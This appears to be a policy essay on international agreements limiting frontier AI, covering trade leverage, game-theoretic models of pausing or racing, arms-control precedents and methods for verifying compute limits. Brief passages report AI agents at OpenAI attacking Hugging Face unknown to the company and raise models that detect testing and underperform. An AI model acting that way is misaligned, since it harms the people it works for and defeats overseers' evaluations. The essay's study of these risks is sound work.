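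But they couldn't switch off the chips already running in Texas, and the effect would take years to build up. The US government has leverage over ASML too, because the machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego. Only the Dutch and German governments signed the September call at the start.

Retaliation is a danger. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended the order within about two months.

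**Markets** have a better record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which applies to anyone selling AI in the EU. So states without a leading developer can already get most leading American developers to accept procedures for assessing severe risks.

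A country with a smaller market has less leverage. In June 2025 Carney's government in Canada dropped its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American technology companies, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

**Talent** gives governments more scope to offer incentives than to make threats. They can fund laboratories and grant visas, but they can't stop a researcher in London or Toronto from taking a job in San Francisco.

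A government that hosts data centres could set conditions on them, such as access for inspectors. Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the call, are sites for large projects linked to OpenAI. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and a developer that objected to Norway's conditions could build there instead.

These trade restrictions suit modest demands. A developer that must choose between two weeks of independent testing and losing its European customers will probably accept the testing. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide its security won't accept a ban on it in exchange for access to a market. Amadori and colleagues would answer that the same government also has to fear losing control of superintelligence. That fear could persuade Washington or Beijing to accept a ban, but the trade restrictions would then add little.

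### Does it need Washington and Beijing?

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China to join. This is hard to dispute for any limit on what laboratories build, because the compact's independent experts can't enter a laboratory in California or Beijing if the US or Chinese government forbids it.

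Burnham's favourite precedent also supports starting with a smaller group. Enikos reports that Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought leaders together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. But those leaders had failing banks at home, and the American and Chinese governments both wanted a rescue. In 2026, by contrast, Trump sees AI mainly as a source of growth that regulation could hamper.

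Britain will also find it hard to stay neutral. Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same UN speech in which he promoted his G20 plan (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Chinese officials may doubt that he can be an honest broker while he is building military AI with one of the parties. Britain did get China to sign a declaration in 2023, but it required nothing of Chinese laboratories.

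Supporters of an early start reply that the first usable standard often survives into later agreements, even if the strongest states had no part in creating it. The Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, offer some evidence. By the end of 2025 California, home to most leading American laboratories, had made publication a legal duty for large frontier developers, and the EU had asked for frameworks in its code. Seoul was not the only cause, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, but the summit turned the practice of a few companies into a standard that legislators could copy.

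The same could happen with "minimum guardrails", a phrase Trump used after meeting Xi in Shenzhen but didn't define. American and Chinese officials will need a definition if they ever want to act on it, and AISI's standards could supply one if they are specific enough to copy. If Washington blocks the compact in the G20, Burnham can still open it to whoever wants to sign, as the Nordic leaders did with their call. For now, he would lose the two signatures that matter most, but he wouldn't have to remove the inspectors to get the others.

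## Would countries with different priorities keep an agreement?

An agreement on AI lasts only while each government would rather keep it than break it. Governments can have different priorities, but each has to gain from the others' restraint and believe it would detect cheating in time to respond.

### What six powers want and fear

The United States, China, the EU, Britain, India and Russia have all published their priorities since the start of 2025. The US government set out its priorities in *America's AI Action Plan*. China's are spread across an "AI Plus" plan for the economy, a framework on AI safety, a white paper on arms control and a regulator's summons to Nvidia. The European Commission issued its *AI Continent Action Plan*, a white paper on defence and the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Britain's priorities appear in its AI Opportunities Action Plan, its Strategic Defence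 Review, an official assessment of cyber threats and Burnham's announcement of 30 November. India's IT ministry published guidelines on AI governance, and its defence ministry listed its reforms for 2025. Russia sent the UN secretary-general its views on military AI in 2025, and Vladimir Putin described the country's aims to an AI conference that November.

| | Wants most from AI | Safety | Cyber | Military use |
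|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Unchallenged technological dominance | Fears that frontier models will help enemies build weapons | Fears attacks on critical infrastructure and tampering with AI systems | Wants to remain the leading military power |
| **China** | AI throughout its economy | Fears misuse and loss of human control | Fears hidden access in American chips | Wants weapons under human control and fears an arms race |
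| **EU** | Computing power and an AI industry of its own | Fears loss of control and large-scale manipulation | Fears models that make attacks easier | Wants to close gaps in its defences and depend less on others |
| **Britain** | Growth, as a maker of AI and not only a buyer | Fears that AI will outrun human control | Fears a divide between organisations that can keep up with AI-assisted attacks and those that can't | Wants AI and autonomy throughout its conventional forces |
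| **India** | Innovation and wide access | Fears harm to individuals, such as deepfakes of women | Wants stronger forces in cyberspace | Wants to adopt AI and robotics faster |
| **Russia** | Models that Russians build and control | Fears dependence on foreign systems | Fears foreign models that shape what Russians believe | Wants no new treaty and considers existing law sufficient |

None of the six makes limiting its own developers its top priority. China, the EU and Britain do name loss of control as a danger. American officials come close in a passage on research, where they admit that nobody understands frontier models well enough to predict their behaviour, and that this makes the models hard to use in defence.

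Most of these governments also worry about criminals or terrorists using powerful models, so misuse is the obvious place to start. Fudan University reported that Bessent said in May that a US–China protocol should make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". That aim lets both governments avoid discussing what they might do to each other, but it is hard to reconcile with the Chinese practice of publishing many of the country's best models. Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a rule against publishing models was meant to protect that lead.

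### One phrase, two promises

Governments can also agree on a phrase and mean different things by it. At the Beijing summit in May, China and the United States endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. The White House connected the phrase to trade deals and a calmer economic relationship, while China's foreign minister connected it to respect for China's "core interests", which include Taiwan. The White House fact sheet didn't mention Taiwan.

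This difference could break an agreement that both sides thought they were keeping. Harding (2026) warned in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that Beijing could treat American arms sales to Taiwan as a breach of the agreed stability and retaliate. Washington would then see the retaliation as the breach.

Governments also mean different things by "sovereignty". As the American official Jacob Helberg used the word, a country can be sovereign while relying on American technology. Putin regards critical dependence on foreign models as a loss of sovereignty, so for him it means having Russian ones. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes control, a foreign chip with a back door or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

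Negotiators who want an agreement to last should describe acts that both sides can observe. For example, a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute leaves less to argue about than a promise of stability.

### When self-defence alarms a rival

Even two governments that want only to be left alone can end up in an arms race, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could seize German trade and colonies. The British saw Germany's new navy as a weapon against them and often overlooked how threatening their own looked to Germany.

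Anthropic's Mythos, which American organisations used defensively, alarmed Beijing in much the same way.

Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, without considering what would happen if neither did. People who argue for racing ahead in AI often leave out the same case.

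Jervis used two simple games to show when states can cooperate. In a Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, which each of them prefers to the rabbit he could catch alone. Each will stay at his post if he trusts the others to stay at theirs, so reassurance can be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. To prevent this, somebody has to make cheating less rewarding.

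Governments' incentives to cooperate on AI may differ from one problem to another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats limits on autonomous weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the worst outcome for a country is to accept limits while a rival secretly builds swarms of drones. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. That seems right for practices that take time, since a laboratory might be happy to spend two more months testing a model if its competitors did the same.

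### How often must inspectors catch a cheat?

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to hold back their most advanced AI. If both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one cheats undetected, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

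Without inspections, A should race. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each.

Now suppose that B would catch A's cheating with probability *p*, early enough to start racing too. A gets 1 if B catches it and 4 if B doesn't, which gives an average of

1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*.

A gets 3 from keeping the agreement and can expect 4 − 3*p* from cheating, where *p* is the chance that inspectors detect a violation. A therefore gains nothing by cheating if *p* is at least 1/3, so inspectors could miss up to two-thirds of violations and still deter them.

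The answer depends heavily on how much a secret lead is worth. If it is worth 10, cheating yields 10 − 9*p* on average, and *p* must be at least 7/9, or about 78%, to deter it. A government that expects superintelligence to decide its security will value a lead roughly this highly.

### What if the cheat fears its own AI?

A state that races in secret may lose control of what it builds. Suppose A values a secret lead at 10 if it keeps control of its AI, and at −20 if it doesn't. The more likely A thinks it is to lose control, the less it expects to gain by cheating. In the table, the values of mutual restraint and an open race remain 3 and 1.

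| Chance that A loses control | Average value of undetected cheating | Detection needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 78% |
| 10% | 7 | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 33% |
| 25% | 2.5 | None |

In the last row, A would keep the agreement even if nobody was watching, provided it expected B to keep it too, because fear has changed the game from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt.

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes it as a Prisoner's Dilemma because states care more about their position relative to a rival than about absolute safety. To them, defeat by a rival feels more immediate than the future danger of a misaligned AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage should also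 expect the race to be extremely dangerous, because racing makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with the low technological uncertainty of the paper's first example, the formulas give two thresholds. A state races whatever its rival does if it thinks the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. It pauses whatever its rival does if it thinks the harm would be more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, it pauses if it expects its rival to pause.

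In the model, a state that is well ahead may also pause because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its only chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. They cite expert letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is weak evidence of willingness to pause, since governments founded those institutes without slowing any developer. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The *Qiushi* essay in November is better evidence, at least for China, because it came from inside the ruling party.

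### When fear weakens the threat

Fear of AI makes cheating less attractive, but it can also weaken the response meant to deter cheating. Suppose an open race is so dangerous that it is worth −1 to each state. If B discovers that A is cheating, B gets −1 by racing and 0 by continuing to hold back, so it would rather hold back. If A knows this and is less afraid than B, A can cheat openly.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, found the same problem in a more detailed model of a pause. In one version, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading state would rather keep waiting than race in response to a rival's secret advance, so no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. After about six months, safety research done during the pause has made racing less dangerous, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible again.

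Countries could threaten violators with something other than an AI race. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let members start with economic pressure, which doesn't require a country harmed by a violation to build a dangerous AI of its own.

### Does a pause get harder to keep?

Catching a cheat helps only if there is still time to respond. In Gan's main example, a state six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, because it has less and less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause. After a one-year pause the follower could overtake in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months, although neither side has cheated and the visible gap hasn't changed.

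Inspectors then have to find violations faster, which costs more. With Gan's chosen values, both states would pay for enough monitoring until about month 19, after which the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. *Plan A* would need its pause to last five years. Some changes help:

- Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, while doubling the cost means that it never starts.
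- If both states also commit to the same safety research, and can check that they are doing it, the agreement lasts until about month 25.
- A follower with as much compute as the leader could overtake in only 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost no agreement would start.

Gan chose most of these numbers for illustration and had no evidence of how much governments value survival or control, so the dates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a long pause should limit the supply of new chips as well as how developers use them.

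In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated anyway would go undetected about 68% of the time. Governments might tolerate those odds in a fishing treaty, but they would probably want much better odds in a treaty on superintelligence.

A related problem is how quickly a state could leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable if the first state to abandon it gains little advantage in the AI race, and if abandoning it would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe for both sides. A state that keeps all its data centres and only allows inspections could expel the inspectors and start training the next day.

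### What these models leave out

All of these calculations treat a state as having a single set of preferences. American presidents face elections every four years, and an agreement that is good for the country over 20 years may be bad for a president before the next election. The models also assume that a state knows what its developers are doing. OpenAI didn't know in July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. If an agreement had banned such attacks, the United States would have broken it without anyone in the government deciding to.

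The worked example also leaves out false alarms. Its inspectors sometimes miss a violation but never accuse an innocent state. Real inspectors would make both mistakes, and if every accusation led to a race, one false accusation could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. An incident channel would at least let the accused government explain itself before the other side reacted.

Roussel and colleagues list further gaps. States may not know who is ahead, and a third country may join the race. A government can also choose something between pausing and racing, such as continuing more slowly with more safety work. Governments in 2026 mostly discuss such options, so treating the choice as only pausing or racing exaggerates how much they would have to give up.

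### Why states rarely limit their weapons

History seems at first to count against the theory. States have nearly always armed without agreed limits, even though they could often have saved a great deal of money by agreeing to keep their relative strength the same.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspections have to reveal enough to show that the state is complying, without revealing so much that its rival learns how to defeat it. When no level of inspection does both, the two sides can't make a deal.

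In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections of its stocks because some were dangerously low and Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing. The great powers did limit battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could count them. Those limits held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They did not cover aircraft or armies because factories could too easily switch from civilian to military planes.

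Disputes over inspections can end in war, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes but kept obstructing inspections. Saddam had reason to fear the inspectors, because they wanted access to his palaces and bodyguards, and the CIA had used earlier inspection teams to help people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist.

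### A treaty that lasted and a treaty that failed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The two governments had very different aims, and the treaty's American supporters also differed among themselves. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that these supporters pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage through the treaty at the same time.

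The Soviet Union wanted to change the status quo, but it still accepted limits on missile defence, and satellites could check most of them. This is evidence against a common objection to arms control. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to change the status quo and so don't want "stability" as Americans define it.

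The ABM Treaty even survived a serious violation. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States complained throughout but stayed in the treaty. Governments can respond to a violation in more ways than the worked example allows, since it assumes that discovery always leads to a race.

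The Biological Weapons Convention was much less successful. It took effect in 1975 and bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian network of laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

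The Biological Weapons Convention's ban was clear, and most countries probably kept it. But the Soviet government broke it. It had little chance of being caught, and it valued the weapons much more than Washington did. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and decided it could manage without them, so it stayed in the Convention even while it suspected cheating. A government that suspected a rival of secretly building superintelligence would find it much harder to stay in an agreement.

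### What carries over to AI?

An AI agreement would face almost the same trade-off between proof and secrecy as arms control. A Chinese laboratory that turned away American inspectors might be hiding a forbidden training run, or it might fear that they would steal its model or find weaknesses in its network. That fear would be reasonable, since the CIA used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy. An agreement should therefore give a suspected state some way to clear itself without opening everything to inspectors.

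Agreements are also harder to keep when civilian use can hide military use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Agreements did best where inspectors could easily tell military from civilian versions and the technology had few other uses, as with long-range missiles. They almost always failed where the two versions looked alike and the technology was widely used. Drones and cyber weapons fall into this "dead zone".

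AI software is hard to limit by agreement, because an inspector who examined a model closely enough to tell defence from attack would also learn other secrets. Frontier training is easier to monitor, at least for now, because it takes a great deal of equipment in a few large places. A limit on training therefore has a better chance than a ban on AI hacking tools. For those tools, governments might do better to agree on targets that nobody may attack.

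An agreement on AI would be harder to keep than one on battleships, for three reasons. Battleships took years to build, but a frontier model can become outdated in months. Private companies build the models and may not tell their own government what has gone wrong, whereas governments ordered the battleships themselves. And a government whose spies steal a model's weights can run the model on chips it already has, while stolen battleship plans still required a shipyard.

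An agreement on AI may be easier to keep than one on missiles in one respect, because a hidden superintelligence could destroy the state that built it, while a hidden missile mainly endangers the enemy. Root (2026) likewise finds, in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. The danger helps only if leaders believe in it. The Soviet government kept making anthrax after an accident had killed its own citizens.

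This is a discouraging time to seek an agreement. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, by 2023 the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe had all collapsed or lost major members, and Russia had suspended its part in inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. New START expired in February 2026. But an analysis in War on the Rocks found that states have made arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

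Jervis advised rivals who don't trust each other to break one large exchange into many small ones. Neither side then loses much if the other cheats, and neither gains enough from cheating once to justify losing later exchanges. The United States and China could start by exchanging reports of AI incidents. If China withheld a report of an intrusion that American officials already knew about, the United States would lose very little and would know not to rely on a Chinese promise about training runs.

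## Can limits on AI development be checked?

Inspectors could already check a limit that only a very large data centre could break. A low limit is much harder to check, because someone could break it with a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building.

Most proposals would limit compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons: frontier training needs a great deal of compute, and a large cluster of chips is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

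### What an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the inspector's job into four parts:

- The models that a state declares really came from the training it declared.
- Those models have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a good enough result on a safety test.
- The known data centres did nothing else.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

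Suppose a Chinese laboratory declares that it spent a month training a medical model on 5,000 chips. An American inspector would want to know that this run produced the medical model and that the model can't also design a pathogen. The inspector would then have to establish that the laboratory didn't train a second model on the same chips at night and doesn't have undeclared chips in a second building.

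In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden buildings to be the first check to fail. The other checks cover chips that inspectors already know about, and in the worst case inspectors can insist that the owner switch those chips off.

### How long would a forbidden run take?

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the allowance.

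An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it manages 40% of that. In a day it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A run of 10²⁴ operations therefore needs about 29,000 chip-days. On 16 chips that takes roughly 1,800 days, or five years.

Scher and colleagues calculate two years, assuming that the cheat doubles the chips' speed by using a less precise number format and keeps them busy half the time. Their figure is safer to rely on, since a determined cheat would do both.

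The limit on further training of existing models, 10²³ operations, is easier to break. Sixteen chips could perform that many operations in about six months on the first set of assumptions and in ten weeks on the second. So a group with an unmonitored half-million-dollar cluster of that size could download a published model and train it past the limit, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit.

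Other draft agreements set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list one at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a run at each limit would take at 40% utilisation.

| Limit on a training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴** | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| **10²⁵** | 50 years | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
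| **10²⁷** | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A violator would have to hide about 80,000 chips to exceed the highest limit within a year, but only 1,000 to exceed the lowest within a month. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could have trained it in about four months.

This doesn't make the high limit better. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they wanted a safety margin. Anyone who secretly exceeds the low limit is probably still far from superintelligence, which may not be true at 10²⁷.

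### Finding the chips

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state would register the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip allowance, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would compare the register with the manufacturers' sales records. If Nvidia had sold 8,000 chips to a cloud company that declared 6,000, the comparison would show a gap of 2,000 chips that had to be explained.

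Registers work best for new chips because few companies can make them. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced logic chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a chain of custody in which each company documents every transfer, while inspectors and cameras monitor the factories. China's chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need the same access there.

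Existing chips are the bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but around a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Ten thousand of those in one building could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in three days.

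Inspectors also need to know where the chips are, which an owner's name doesn't reveal. To check, a server at a known location can send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this method as close to ready and cites an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years. It suits owners who want to prove that they are honest, but a cheat can decline the software update or leave the chips offline.

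Analysts can use satellite images to search for undeclared chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must shed as much heat. Cooling towers are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres, and analysts can see them from space. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software for detecting data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size.

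At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container.

Electricity records help in a similar way, because a data centre uses nearly as much power at night as during the day. However, aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use steady power, and a cheat could hide the chips in a disused smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit all such sites. Ansari found no published figures for how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm, which governments would want before accusing a rival.

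Both methods are ready for use on large sites, and satellites need no permission from the country below. But these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They also point out that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

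Scher and colleagues would have states monitor the largest clusters first, because those could do the most damage. Clusters above 10,000 chips would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. These deadlines roughly match the time the smallest cluster in each range would need for a run of 10²⁴ operations. The schedule is less safe for the largest clusters in each range. The operator of a 9,000-chip cluster would have ten days to register it and could finish a forbidden run in less than two.

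### Finding out what the chips are doing

On-site inspection is the most mature method, and Ansari rates it ready now. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and install seals and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

A rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers. If inspectors can't tell which, they can ask the owner to switch it off and then check that it stays off. This is reliable, but the owner loses all legitimate use of the chips, so governments have a strong interest in finding a better method.

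Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with at most 20 a year in each country. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Nobody could empty a large data centre unnoticed in that time, but the operator could stop a training run and delete the files.

A more serious flaw in the draft is that a challenge inspection requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Baker and colleagues mention a rule from nuclear inspections that would help, under which a state that refuses to cooperate is presumed to have broken the agreement. That presumption can be wrong, as it was when American officials made it about Saddam Hussein.

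Some devices inside a chip could monitor its work. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them. A stronger design adds a small security processor in a sealed case. The processor records the chip's work and erases its secret keys if anyone opens the case. Ansari estimates, from earlier studies, that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and about four more years to get enough of it into use. He argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has broken it.

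Getting governments to trust chips that send data to inspectors may be harder than engineering them. The Chinese government already suspects that American chips allow hidden access, so it is unlikely to welcome chips designed to share data. The US government would be just as wary of such chips from Huawei.

Devices installed beside the chips avoid some of these problems, because both governments could take them apart before installation and engineers could fit them to existing hardware. One such device, a network tap, copies the data that chips send one another. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so the traffic is a good clue to which of the two the chips are doing. Inspectors could even require slow cables, which would let a company keep serving its customers but prevent it from training large models.

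Baker and colleagues say these taps still need research, both to build them securely and to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. The record would be evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the agreement allowed it.

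Software can also guess what a cluster is doing from its power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. The operators of those clusters weren't trying to disguise their work, and Ansari found no systematic test in which operators were.

### Re-running part of the training

A developer can save a copy of its model at regular intervals during training and register a digital fingerprint of each copy. Later, an inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the saved copy using the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If it doesn't, the developer trained the model in some other way.

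The inspector doesn't need to repeat the whole run. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has lied about ten of them. An inspector who repeats 100 intervals at random has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the ten.

This method is still at the research stage. Small differences in how chips round numbers can make a re-run give different results even when the developer has been honest. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data designed to defeat the check.

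Even a perfect match shows only that the declared run happened, so inspectors must also check that the chips had no time left for another. They would estimate the chips' total work from power meters and subtract what the owner has declared. At 40% use, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, so a 10% error in the estimate would be as large as a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations. Meters accurate enough for electricity billing may therefore be too inaccurate for this agreement, at least at large sites. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ operations could tolerate far larger errors.

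Inspectors also have to examine the model. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body could test the models from permitted training runs, and lower the limits if those models were more capable than expected. The same fingerprints could show that the model tested is the one that customers later use. Fingerprints wouldn't help if a model detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability, a problem raised by the UN's scientific panel.

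### Asking people

A secret project needs staff, and some of them may reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview many of them and notice when several leave their jobs without taking new ones. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals.

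Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The draft treaty would cancel any contract that forbids employees to report violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues consider these methods nearly ready but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A defector did expose the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only 14 years after the treaty banning it took effect.

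Secret projects may also come to need fewer people, which would leave fewer potential defectors who could reveal them. Companies already use AI to help build their next models, as AISI's directors told Burnham.

Countries can spy on each other's AI development without an agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, and their draft agreement borrows a promise from the ABM Treaty not to interfere with the other side's satellites. Intelligence is useful for deciding where to inspect but less useful for persuading other countries. Because the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion was wrong, many countries would want to see the evidence if a government accused China on the basis of an intercepted message. That government might then have to reveal how it got the message.

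Every method misses something, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining several. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. The real chance would be lower if a state hid its chips on a military base with carefully chosen staff and its own power station, because this would weaken most of the methods at once.

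### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The 16 unmonitored chips that the treaty allows could perform that many in about 18 days, so the allowance would no longer be safe.

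The number of chips that inspectors have to look for would fall at the same rate. A project that needs 10,000 chips now is visible in satellite images. In two years it would need about 1,000, and its building would look like a supermarket in those images. Training efficiency also improves in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed for training about sevenfold.

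A company can charge less for the use of an AI model because it runs the finished model more efficiently, even though training that model would take as much compute as before. Inspectors should focus on the compute needed for training.

Scher and colleagues' research ban is meant to slow the fall in the computing power needed to train advanced AI. It is the hardest part of their treaty to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new algorithm. Without the ban, the technical body would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered hardware that millions of people own. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

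Someone evading the limits can also spread a training run over many sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips add up to about 1,000 chips. The draft treaty forbids linking small clusters for this purpose, but an inspector would have to find the link, and none of the sites would stand out. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, so this is more a future risk than a present one.

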